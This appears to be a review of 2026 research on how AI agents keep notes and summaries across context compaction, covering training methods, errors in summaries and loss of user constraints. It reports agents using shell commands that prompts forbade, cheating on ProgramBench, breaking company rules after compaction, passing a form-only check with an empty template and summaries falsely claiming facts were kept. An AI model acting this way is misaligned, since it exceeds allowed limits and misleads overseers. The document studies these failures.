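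*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward model to score each step an agent takes. The agent can search a history, add a note, skip what it found, or stop. The reward model first learns scores from rules, such as one that checks whether a search found needed evidence, and then learns to prefer the scores of a stronger reasoning model. However, the algorithm averages the step scores into one reward for the run and bases every token's advantage on that average, so a good note in a poor run can still become less probable. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, the agent scored 61.0 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 58.7 for the best earlier trained method.

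### Ordinary files in a training gym

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Coding Agent Memory Gym, four environments in which an agent does its task and keeps notes through an ordinary command line instead of special memory commands. Each run has its own folder, the workspace, which is kept through every context replacement until the run ends.

| Environment | Task | What the agent may need to remember | Action limit |
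|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Make six related purchases | The customer's preferences and earlier choices | 42 |
| Coding | Repair a fault in a software project | The diagnosis, failed repairs and test results | 40 |
| DeepResearch | Answer a question by searching and reading | Evidence and where it came from | 40 |
| AutoResearch | Build a machine-learning model | Which experiments worked | 30 |

During the invoice agent's first hour in the coding environment, its context would nearly fill up. The harness would then prompt it to use its next action to write or update a file named CONTINUATION.md, with a maximum size of 8,192 bytes. The agent would record the two rounding steps, the failed repairs and the next test to run. The harness checks that the file has changed and isn't empty, then clears the conversation. The new context contains the original task, the tool instructions and the file's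 location, but not its contents, so the agent has to open the file to continue from its notes. If the write fails, the old context stays in place and the harness prompts the agent again.

The agent can also keep any other notes. In Shop, the harness replaces the context after every correct purchase, and a later request can depend on an earlier choice without repeating it. In one run, the agent wrote "Confirmed cake flavor: chocolate" in a file of its own before buying a cake mix. It read its notes at the start of each new purchase and completed all six purchases.

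The harness checks only the form of the continuation file. In one AutoResearch run, the agent saved a template with placeholders such as NEXT_ACTION unfilled. After the replacement, the agent found nothing useful in the file, so it looked through the workspace, reread its broken program and fixed a bug it had failed to fix before. The task's files can preserve a lot of the agent's progress even when its notes are worthless.

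### How a note earns reward

Luo and colleagues call their training method CAMG-RL. It uses PPO and treats writing a note like any other action. The advantage of the agent's response at step $t$, before scaling, is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k - V(h_t)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $V(h_t)$ is the critic's prediction from the context before the response. In the coding environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if hidden tests pass. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the text of a note.

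The formula has no discount for distance, so a note written at the start of a run can receive as much credit as one written just before the end. As with SUPO's summaries, a useless line in the note gets the same credit as the line that made the repair succeed. The paper also tested a version that used the critic to calculate a separate advantage for each token. That version scored 4.3 points lower on average, perhaps because the critic's predictions were too noisy to distinguish between individual tokens.

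### What CAMG-RL achieved

In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 12,800 runs, spread evenly over the four environments. They also trained the same model with two other forms of memory: CompactionRL's learned summaries, and AgeMem, which gives the agent six dedicated tools for short-term and long-term memory. The table shows success rates in per cent on 128 new tasks per environment. For Shop, the rate counts individual purchases.

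| Method | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with files | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| AgeMem | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| CompactionRL | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| CAMG-RL | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

Training with summaries raised the average by 30.6 points and adding files raised it another 6.4, so much of CAMG-RL's improvement doesn't depend on files. The 6.4-point difference amounts to nine coding tasks, 18 AutoResearch tasks and six DeepResearch tasks, though the DeepResearch difference could be chance. Five training runs per method support the overall result, with CAMG-RL averaging 55.3% (standard deviation 2.9) and CompactionRL 47.1% (standard deviation 3.5).

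The lead seems to come from the agent's own notes. When Luo and colleagues retrained the agent with CONTINUATION.md as its only memory file, it averaged 41.8%, below CompactionRL. When an agent trained with all its files was left with only CONTINUATION.md, its success in Shop fell to zero, and it kept trying to write to files it could no longer use.

In another version, the update excluded every response in which the agent used a memory file, and average success fell to 21.1%. The agent could still take notes, but training no longer directly reinforced the good ones. This result may exaggerate the value of good notes, because the update also excluded any task work in those responses. In addition, an agent that can't write a valid continuation file never reaches the second purchase in Shop.

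The paper also reports how often the agent used memory beyond what the harness required, meaning that it saved a fact, retrieved it later and then used it in the task. The required continuation file doesn't count. The share of runs with such use rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. The agent still didn't do this in most runs, though in some it had little need to, since 35% of the runs in the final test finished without a context replacement.

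Reliable note-keeping often wasn't enough to finish the task. In the coding test, the harness replaced the context in 94 of the 128 runs. The agent wrote its continuation file and read it back in all 94, but only 12 of those runs succeeded. The other 22 successes came from the 34 runs that fit in one context. Difficult repairs take longer, so the replacements may not have caused the failures. Most of the failed runs ended with a wrong repair, and most of the rest reached the action limit.

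### Blank notes and another task's notes

Luo and colleagues tested whether the contents of an agent's notes matter, since an agent could write notes in its successful runs without gaining anything from them. They took runs in which the trained agent had saved something before its first context replacement and made three copies of each run at that point. The first copy continued with its memory files intact, the second with the files emptied, and the third with notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. The code, data and other task files were the same in all three.

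Blanking the notes lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and inserting another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. Both changes lowered success in every environment. Blanking had its largest effect in Shop, where success fell by 29.4 points. The agent has few other records of an earlier preference there, whereas a coding agent can still inspect the code it has changed.

This is good evidence that the agent uses what it writes. The size of the effect applies only to the first replacement, because the agent could take new notes afterwards. Perhaps surprisingly, another task's notes did less harm on average than blank files. They may have contained procedures that also suited the new task, although the paper doesn't test this.

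### Why file commands may be easier to learn

A language model encounters many shell commands in the code and documentation on which it first trains, a stage called pre-training. Luo and colleagues argue that this gives it a head start in using files as memory, while it has to learn a specially designed memory tool almost from nothing. To test this, they measured the surprisal of memory commands under the untrained model:

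$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p(x_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the command and $p(x_j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A lower value means the model is more likely to produce the command. The table compares file commands with AgeMem's tools, first in AgeMem's own format and then in the format Qwen normally uses to call tools.

| Purpose | File commands | AgeMem's format | Qwen's usual format |
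|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 1.193 | 1.398 | 1.359 |
| Retrieve | 0.076 | 0.474 | 0.560 |
| Revise | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.245 |
| Remove | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.255 |

For retrieval, the typical token has a probability of about 0.93 in a file command and 0.62 in an AgeMem command. The difference is smaller for storing a fact. For revising or removing one, the difference disappears or slightly reverses when AgeMem's tools use Qwen's usual format. These results therefore support the familiarity explanation most clearly for retrieval.

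The shell tool's name doesn't explain the difference, since renaming it tool_kappa changed the surprisal by at most 0.013. Removing the shell documentation from the prompt didn't make AgeMem's tools more probable for storing facts either, so competition from a documented alternative wasn't making them less probable. These tests show which commands the untrained model tends to produce, but not which training data led to that tendency.

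Reinforcement learning can only reward commands that the model produces. Under the same training as CAMG-RL, the AgeMem agent tried to use its memory tools in 53 of 261,941 responses. Only one of those attempts worked, and 49 failed because the agent got the format wrong. Its 16.7% in Shop equals an average of one purchase out of six.

AgeMem was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its agent had to decide for itself when to shorten the context, while the harness prompted the CAMG-RL agent to write its continuation file. In 33 of the 128 DeepResearch tests, the AgeMem agent did not shorten its context in time, and the harness ended the run. AgeMem's original training method, which directly rewards the use of its tools, raised its average from 25.3% to 38.7%, with complete chains in 14.1% of runs. A model can evidently learn unfamiliar tools with more help during training.

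Luo and colleagues also changed a single tool, making the agent edit files through a command called apply_patch instead of the shell. Average success fell from 54.4% to 48.6%, and even after training, 11.7% of the agent's responses had formatting errors that stopped them from running. But the agent had to use apply_patch for its task work as well as its notes, so clumsier code editing could explain part of the drop.

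### A teacher that scores each token

*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, replaces the task reward with on-policy distillation. Its method, CAMP-II, trains Qwen3.5-4B as the student and uses a larger frozen model, Qwen3.8-27B, as the teacher, which scores every token the student writes. CAMP-II calculates each token's advantage as *RECAP* does, but with the teacher's probability in place of the agent's own probability under its old context.

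Suppose the invoice agent writes in its notes that correcting only the tax rounding breaks refunds. If the student gives the word "refunds" a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and training makes the word more probable. Each word gets its own signal without the agent having to finish the repair first.

CAMP-II's teacher reads only what the student can read, and its advantage comes from being a stronger model. Neither model can determine which fact will matter an hour later, so the teacher can only assess what a good note would contain at that moment.

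The paper tested this judgement with pairs of notes, one from the current task and one from another. The teacher gave the right note a higher probability in 76.5% of decisions when the notes were files, 70.0% when they were compaction summaries and 63.8% when they were entries written with dedicated memory tools. A second test paired each note with a copy in which only the key facts were replaced with facts from a different task. The teacher preferred the original in all 60 file notes, 55 of 60 summaries and 50 of 60 tool entries. These tests show that the teacher can recognise facts from the wrong task. They don't measure whether it can choose which of several relevant facts to save, which is harder.

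### How familiarity affects distillation

Distillation also depends on what the student already does. Luo and colleagues analyse a simplified choice between two tokens, one of which the teacher prefers. Let $Q_0$ be the student's initial probability of producing it and $Q^*$ the teacher's. The gap between them in log-odds is

$$u_0 = \ln\frac{Q^*}{1-Q^*} - \ln\frac{Q_0}{1-Q_0}$$

When the student rarely produces the token, the number of training examples it needs is approximately

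$$N \approx \frac{1}{2\lambda Q_0 u_0}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of a training step. If the teacher's probability is 0.5, a student that starts at 0.00001 needs about 58 times as many examples to close half the gap as one that starts at 0.001, according to the paper's exact calculation. Real commands contain many tokens whose probabilities change together, so the formula explains the trend but can't predict how long training will take.

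MemOPD, another distillation method used as a baseline, requires the agent to rewrite a compact memory at every step. When Qwen3.5-4B trained this way without prior examples, it scored zero in every environment because it never submitted a successful answer. After supervised training on examples, it scored 51.8%. The model therefore needed some familiarity with the format at the start, and the examples could supply much of it.

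### What CAMP-II achieved

Luo and colleagues trained and tested CAMP-II on a revised suite that keeps Shop, Coding and AutoResearch, drops DeepResearch, and adds office work (General) and website design (Visual). They also retrained their earlier reward-based method, now called CAMP-I, on the new suite with the same number of runs as CAMP-II. The Visual column shows an average quality score, and the others show success rates in per cent.

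| Model | Shop | Coding | AutoResearch | General | Visual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B student | 77.3 | 27.3 | 46.1 | 39.8 | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| CAMP-I, trained on rewards | 85.2 | 32.0 | 38.3 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| CAMP-II, trained by the teacher | 100.0 | 37.5 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 40.2 | 64.6 |
| 27B teacher | 100.0 | 63.3 | 83.6 | 93.0 | 40.3 | 76.0 |

CAMP-II beat the reward-based method by 10.4 points, and its average had a standard deviation of 0.5 over five training runs. The reward-based method produced better websites, however, and outscored even the teacher on them. Reward training can do this when it improves on something the teacher does poorly. CAMP-II's Visual score almost exactly matched the teacher's.

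The comparison slightly favours distillation because the reward-based method had 6,400 training runs here, half as many as in the first paper, and CAMP-II learned from a much stronger teacher model. The teacher also scored ordinary task actions, so CAMP-II could have improved at coding and office work without keeping better notes.

Further tests suggest that the gain depends heavily on the notes. When the training update ignored the tokens written to memory, most of the gain disappeared. When it ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the average was still 63.3%. CAMG-RL's test did not include this random-token control. Replacing files with compaction or dedicated memory tools, while keeping the same teacher, lowered the score by 16 to 17 points.

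### Writing and reading back without being told

Luo and colleagues studied the trained agent in 65 runs of Terminal-Bench, which wasn't part of its training. The agent wrote 337 continuation notes, read 329 of them back after exactly one context replacement, and never read three of them again. It averaged 5.2 notes per run, compared with 1.7 for the untrained student. Some of this difference could come from the trained agent working longer and filling its context more often.

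The harness required most of these notes. Only 13.2% came at least one step before a context replacement, though this was twice the untrained student's share. The requirement was removed to test whether the agent depended on it, so the harness replaced the context whether or not the agent had saved anything. The trained agent still averaged 62.6% on the five environments, compared with 64.6% with the requirement. A student trained without the requirement from the start reached 64.0%.

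An agent that had learned only to satisfy the harness's check would probably have lost more than two points. But the test measures task success, not how many notes the agent wrote. Files produced during the task could also have helped the agent recover, as they did in the AutoResearch run with the unfilled template.

### Comparing the two sets of results

CAMP-II averaged 64.6% in the second paper, where the retrained reward-based method scored 54.2%. CAMG-RL's average of 54.4% in the first paper isn't comparable with these scores because the two papers used different test suites. The same untrained 4B model scores 17.4% in the first suite and 45.3% in the second, and its score in Shop alone rises from 11.6% to 77.3%. The second suite allows contexts of up to 65,536 tokens before each response, about twice the earlier limit, and up to 64 responses, each of which can contain several tool calls.

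The harness matters just as much on public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, CAMG-RL raised the 4B model's score from 7.6% to 15.8%, about the same as an untrained 35B model from the same family. In *RECAP*'s experiments, Qwen3.5-4B solved 45.8% with summaries before any such training. Luo and colleagues gave every model they compared the same limits, so the improvement can be real, but a small model trained to keep notes may not match a larger one under looser limits. CAMP-II improved the 4B model by 6.9 points on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro V2, a harder set of software repairs, using only tasks that need no network access.

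Both papers have the same two lead authors. The largest model trained in either paper has nine billion parameters. Larger models may already take useful notes when prompted, as Claude did while playing Pokémon, so this kind of training may help them less. The agents lose their files at the end of each run, so neither paper tests notes that carry over into later sessions.

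## Errors that enter through summaries and notes

When Luo and colleagues blanked a trained agent's notes, it finished fewer tasks. If an agent relies on its notes this way, errors in them can also affect its work. A summary can omit a fact, keep a conclusion without its evidence, describe something that never happened, or state a guess as fact. A correct note also doesn't help if the agent never acts on it.

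### Omission

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) tested how long facts survive repeated compaction. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast Anthropic model, was given ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline. They appeared once, in a file that the test harness then deleted. The agent audited 64 source files over sixteen phases, with compaction at 100,000 tokens, and at the end had to write the ten facts into its report.

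In one run, the agent had only its summaries to rely on. The first summary contained none of the ten facts, and neither did 105 of the next 107. The other two contained all ten because one of the agent's file searches had happened to bring the facts back into its context, but they were lost again one compaction later.

In the other run, the harness stored the ten facts separately and added all of them to the context after each of the 138 compactions. The summaries were still unreliable, and 85 of them, including the last 72, contained none of the facts.

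Both agents listed all ten facts in their final reports. The agent without the store found them by searching the harness's session files on disk, using shell commands that every prompt had forbidden. A tester who graded only the report would not have noticed that facts had been lost, so testers have to check every summary and trace where the final answer came from.

Saha made one run per condition and did not train the model to summarise. The facts had no bearing on the audit, which may be why the summaries dropped them. Saha also put the facts in the store beforehand, so the second run tests whether the store delivers them, not whether an agent would have saved them. *What to Keep, What to Forget*, also from 2026, reports a milder loss. In its test, an agent read a long document in chunks, with twelve facts spread through the text. The agent recalled 33% to 56% of the facts with repeated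 summaries, compared with about 95% when it could retrieve the original text.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide such losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, whereas a user's instructions may exist only in the conversation. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) makes the damage easier to measure by using only tasks that the agent reliably solves before compaction. When the context was compacted to about a tenth of its original size, the agent solved 46.0% to 68.5% of these tasks, depending on which model wrote the compacted version.

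Models sometimes leave a fact out of their notes because they have not yet understood it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra passed notes along a chain while working out the rules of artificial worlds. When one note lacked a fact, the next supplied it in only 14% to 15% of cases. A note by the worlds' designer fitted every rule within the same length limit. The models left rules out because they had not worked them out, so a longer summary would not have helped.

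### Conclusions without their evidence

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, studied memories that keep an answer but lose the figures behind it. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at 4 dollars and 9 pens at 2 dollars, which comes to 46 dollars. A planted remark that the pens cost 27 dollars leads the model to a total of 55. A new session then starts with only a short memory of the first, and the user points out that the pens subtotal is wrong. Kwon measures how often the model recovers:

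$$RR = \Pr\big[M(m,\delta) = y^* \mid \text{drift}\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $m$ the memory, $\delta$ a correction that locates the error without giving the answer, and $y^*$ the right answer. "Drift" means the model accepted the wrong answer earlier.

When the memory kept only the wrong total, the recovery rate on arithmetic was 0% for both Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and xAI's Grok 4.3. When it kept the prices and quantities instead, the rate was 99% for Llama and 100% for Grok. Padding the total-only memory with filler until it was at least as long as the other made no difference. These results come from 96 trials for Llama and 24 for Grok.

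The zero is unsurprising, since no model can work out 46 from 55 without the items. With an empty memory, both models declined to answer in all 96 trials. But with only the old conclusion in memory, Llama returned a wrong total in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%, and Grok's wrong answer was always the old one.

Kwon bases the claim that a lossy memory can be worse than none on this result, which held for four of the eight models tested. The other four, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, declined to answer in both conditions. But when the output format required a number, as many tool calls do, GPT-5.4 returned the old total in 72% of trials, Opus in 85% and Sonnet in all of them. With an empty memory, these three models never returned that total, though a forced answer could be wrong in other ways. The planted errors may exaggerate the danger. When the memory dropped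 the figures from ten arithmetic mistakes of Llama's own, Llama declined to answer every time.

Keeping the figures carries a different risk. When the memory had room for only some of the items, Opus returned the sum of those items without a warning in all 96 trials. When the memory also had a line stating how many of the original items it held, Opus flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only 6.

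A tester can detect lost evidence by correcting the agent after a compaction and checking whether it can recalculate. Asking only for the conclusion won't reveal the problem, because the memory still contains the conclusion.

### Invention

A stronger model doesn't always write a better memory, but it did in one of Kwon's tests. Either Llama or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the memories, and Llama always answered the questions, with 24 trials per condition. Neither model had special training in writing memories. With running summaries from LangChain, a software library for building agents, using Claude as the writer instead of Llama raised recovery on arithmetic from 38% to 88%, because Claude kept the line items.

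The result was different with mem0, a product in which a model extracts facts from a conversation and saves them in a searchable store. Memories contained an average of 32.4 figures that had never appeared in the conversation, up from 25.6. Recovery on arithmetic fell from 25% to 12%, or from six trials to three, while recovery on logic puzzles rose from 25% to 46%. Some of the new figures were correct calculations, so the count overstates fabrication. But even correct figures can make it harder to find the few prices and quantities that determine the total.

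In Saha's long audit, the harness supplied the ten planted facts but not the audit plan, which existed only in the conversation. Late in the run, the agent was working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206", although the audit had only sixteen phases and 64 files. It skipped two real phases and checked finished files again, and each new summary repeated the invented numbering. In a pilot run, the first summary included a statement that all ten facts had been kept, but it contained none of them.

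Detecting invented details requires comparing each statement in a summary with its source record. *MEMOIR* (2026) includes two prompts for this. One is for checking whether the source entries support everything in a digest, and the other instructs the checker to search hard for a fabrication. Neither tests for missing details, so an empty digest would pass both. Testers therefore also need to run a test for omissions.

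Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, remove unsupported summary entries automatically. They traced 83% of failed runs with a widely used summariser to an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and most of those entries had no support in any environment output. However, compaction prompts ask for next steps, so successful runs presumably carry out unsupported entries too, and the 83% figure alone can't show that these entries cause failures.

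One remedy for invented entries in summaries needs no training of the agent or the summariser. A separate model checks whether each entry has a source in the environment's outputs or the previous summary, and the harness deletes entries that have none. If an invented entry passes the check once, the next check can accept it because it appears in the previous summary.

### Guesses that harden into facts

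ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions, so an agent has to infer the rules from what happens when it acts. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. The agent inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" without having confirmed it, and relied on it from then on. The paper reports only this one case, and doesn't name the model or establish whether the guess was wrong.

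A note can discourage an agent from running the test that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed", becomes less likely to try the API again, and so never learns that it works. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how memory products can rewrite a hedged remark as a settled fact, which the agent then follows. Wrong entries also tend to persist. In chains of notes by GPT-6.1 Sol, the next note repeated a wrong fact in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 49% and 20%. Wrong facts were uncommon overall, making up only 6% of the facts in Sol's late notes and 4% in Astra's.

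Wu, Passenger and Song argue for writing rules as code, because an agent can run code against its recorded history. Suppose the agent believes it has 40 moves per level. Instead of recording this in a prose note, it could write a function that takes the current board and an action and predicts the next board, with the level ending after the fortieth move. The agent could then replay the log through the function. If the log contained a forty-first move in a level, the agent would learn that the rule is false without taking another action in the game.

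They then studied seven runs in which agents kept scripts as well as prose notes, and the harness wrote a complete log. One run used Claude Opus 4.7, three used Claude Opus 5 and three used Qwen3.8-27B, all without further training. The agents never removed a claim from the notes. In one game, an agent correctly described the player as two cells wide, added a "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION" saying it was one cell wide, and restored the first description eighty actions later. Both claims stayed in the file, and the agent had to consult the log to decide between them.

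These runs show how code can help, but they don't compare it with prose under equal conditions. Code can also contain a rule that was true only when the agent wrote it. In another game, the direction of one control reversed between levels, so a script that matched the whole log of one level failed on the next. Two of the three Opus 5 runs fixed this by making the direction an input that the agent had to set for each level. Such outdated rules become a larger problem when notes carry over into later sessions.

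A tester can check whether compaction turns guesses into stated facts by planting a remark such as "the tax table may be out of date" and seeing whether "may be" survives several compactions. The tester should also check whether the agent verifies the remark before relying on it.

### Failure to use what is stored

Saha also gave Claude Sonnet 5 a programming task with four relevant notes in a memory store, tools for reading them and instructions to use them. The agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two further runs, the harness inserted the notes automatically, and the agent looked up more of the stored material. All three runs completed the task.

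Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, developed a separate memory agent at Meta for this problem. At every step, it reads the task description, the latest eight messages and its own store of facts and past attempts. It then updates the store and either sends the acting agent a short reminder or sends nothing. In one simulated airline case, a customer claimed Gold status although the records showed an ordinary membership. The acting agent paid compensation when it worked alone. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the acting agent to rely on the verified record.

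Claude Opus 4.6 served as the memory agent in the main tests, without special training. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations.

| Benchmark | Acting model | Tasks | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
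| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 278 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 278 | 66.2 | 68.7 |

Sonnet solved seven more command-line tasks and 19 more customer-service tasks with the reminders. Opus solved only two and seven more, which could be chance. Some of Sonnet's improvement may come from having a stronger model review its work at every step. In a separate comparison on τ²-Bench, Sonnet solved 60.8% of tasks when Opus advised it from recent messages with no stored memory, and 61.2%, one task more, with the full memory agent. The full memory agent led by more, 64.3% to 61.0%, when Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the airline, retail and telecom domains equal weight.

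A tester also needs a rule for deciding whether an agent used a memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) counts a memory as used when the agent takes an action that contains something specific to that memory. If a stored note warns that a program retries without waiting, planning to add a delay counts as using the note, but printing the relevant code does not.

### What remains unknown about trained writers

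Saha, Kwon, and Wu, Passenger and Song all used existing models without training them to write summaries or notes, and only the Meta study trained the model that wrote them. In that study, an untrained Qwen3.5-27B memory agent lowered a larger Qwen model's average reward on command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the memory agent on examples raised the reward to 0.720, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.734. On 85 new Terminal-Bench tasks, the larger model solved three more with the trained memory agent than it did alone. It is unclear from these scores whether training made the memory agent omit and invent less or mainly taught it when to stay silent.

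*AutoCompact*'s training made omissions rarer, but its check was poorly suited to finding false statements. An outcome reward could even encourage an agent to record guesses as facts. If a guess is usually right, an agent that acts on it at once will finish sooner than one that checks it first, and some developers penalise long runs. None of these studies tested for this effect.

### A planted-fact test

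A developer can test a trained writer, and the same model before training, with a procedure like this:

1. **Plant the facts.** Early in the invoice agent's run, state an exact fact with its source, such as an error code from a named test log. Add a hedged guess and a total with the figures behind it. State each of them once, then delete any file that contains them.
2. **Force several compactions.** Give the agent ordinary work between them. Save every summary and note, and block access to old session files.
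3. **Copy the run.** In one copy, ask for the fact and its source. In another, assign a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it, because the question itself could remind the agent. In a third, correct one of the figures and ask for the new total.
4. **Add controls.** Repeat the dependent task with the fact restored to the context, and again with an empty memory.

| Result | Likely error |
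|---|---|
| The fact is missing from the summary and the answer | Omission |
| The agent gives the old total but can't recalculate it | Lost evidence |
| The agent gives a source that isn't in the record | Invention |
| The agent states the hedged guess as certain | Hardened guess |
| The agent recalls the fact when asked, but its action ignores it | Failure to use |

The developer should repeat the whole run, because ten facts in one summary are not ten independent trials. Saha's summaries always contained either all ten facts or none. Twenty complete runs without a loss would rule out, with 95% confidence, only loss rates above about 14% per run.

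## Whether limits on the agent's actions survive compaction

The invoice agent's user told it to ask before deleting anything. This is a constraint, an instruction that limits the agent's actions but doesn't change its task. While the agent runs tests and edits the rounding code, the constraint doesn't affect its work, so a summary can omit it and still look complete. The constraint matters only when the agent is about to delete something, which may be several compactions later.

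### Why constraints are easy to lose

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests that constraints get lost because a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue, though not correctly, without them. The study covered 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints, including both requirements for the finished software and limits on the agent. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

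Training won't correct this if the outcome reward doesn't penalise violations. Suppose four runs of the invoice task all end with passing tests, but in two of them the agent deleted the archive of old invoices without asking. Each run gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't discourage the deletions. If the developer also penalises long runs, as Cursor does, the agent may even get a slightly higher reward for not stopping to ask. A reward for unchanged behaviour, such as *RECAP*'s, can also fail to penalise the omission.

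The same study used ProgramBench to test whether rules survive compaction. In this benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The user's first message contains three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. The harness replaced the whole history with a summary and explicitly prompted the model to include constraints that should persist. Even so, the summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

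OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to support compaction, but that training evidently doesn't guarantee that constraints survive in every harness. The test used plain-text summaries in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and GPT-5.4 may do better with OpenAI's own compaction. The lost rules don't explain the cheating, because it began before the first compaction.

### How quickly losses add up

Suppose that each compaction keeps a given constraint with a probability of 95%, and that the losses are independent. The probability that the constraint survives ten compactions is

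$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To still have a 95% chance after ten compactions, the agent would need to keep the constraint 99.5% of the time at each one.

Independence is a strong assumption because some constraints are easier to lose than others. If half of them always survive and the other half have a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, an average of 95% still survive the first compaction. About 67% remain after ten, because the durable half is intact. The departure from independence is much larger in ProgramBench, where the first summary kept about 69% of the rules on average. If every later loss were independent and equally likely, only 3% would remain after ten compactions, but about 36% did, partly because the models differ so much.

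Estimates of how many constraints survive a single compaction vary widely. In the real coding sessions, 81% survived the next summary, or about 75% according to a second judging model. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an average of only 17% survived. They inserted constraints such as "don't act until I tell you to" into the first user message of conversations about 100,000 tokens long, then compacted them with several methods. Most of the summarising models were small or medium-sized open models. The 17% also excludes requirements for the finished product, which are the easiest to keep and made up over a third of the constraints in the real sessions.

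The artificial conversations don't fully explain the low retention. When Wang and colleagues used 126 constraints that occurred naturally in reports of software faults, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Retention was considerably higher with shorter histories, at about 90% for 10,000 tokens on one set of agent conversations. Saying that a constraint was important also helped, but at best it raised retention only from 24% to 38%.

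### What agents do after losing a rule

An agent that loses a rule during compaction may still behave well, because the forbidden action never comes up or because the model is cautious anyway. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often such an agent breaks the rule. Each test begins with a rule, continues with harmless work and ends with a request to do something the rule forbids. For example, a company forbids sending email to outsiders, and the agent is later asked to send a contract to an external lawyer. The agent responds with one simulated tool call, and a program checks whether the call breaks the rule.

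Five of the nine tasks involve company rules that a model couldn't guess: email only within the company, write only in English, don't send status reports by email, deploy software only in one region, and spend no more than $100. The other four involve actions that many models refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database, reading a private security key, disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs. The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation, out of 27 runs per model in each condition.

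| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Violations rose from 0% to 50% on the company rules but only to 6% on the other four tasks. A safety test built on obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss most of the problem. DeepSeek and Kimi violated the rules more often after compaction than when they had never received them, though the difference was only six runs out of 27 for DeepSeek and three for Kimi. Chen suggests that this happens because the summary omits the rule while making the pending task seem normal.

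Losing the rule, rather than compaction itself, seems to cause the violations. In 405 compacted runs with five of the models, none of the 90 in which the rule survived had a violation, compared with 38% of the other 315. Chen also edited summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. The model broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back.

Which model writes the summary matters more than which model acts on it. In tests with company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Switching to a cheaper summariser could therefore make a careful agent less safe, even if the agent's own model stays the same.

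Every run ended with a request for the forbidden action, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The summaries were also very short. As Chen reduced their maximum length from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Composer's summaries are longer, at about 1,000 tokens, but they also cover much longer histories. Violations also increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. Chen also found that someone who can place text in the agent's context can make the agent more likely to lose a rule.

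### When the summary omits the rule on purpose

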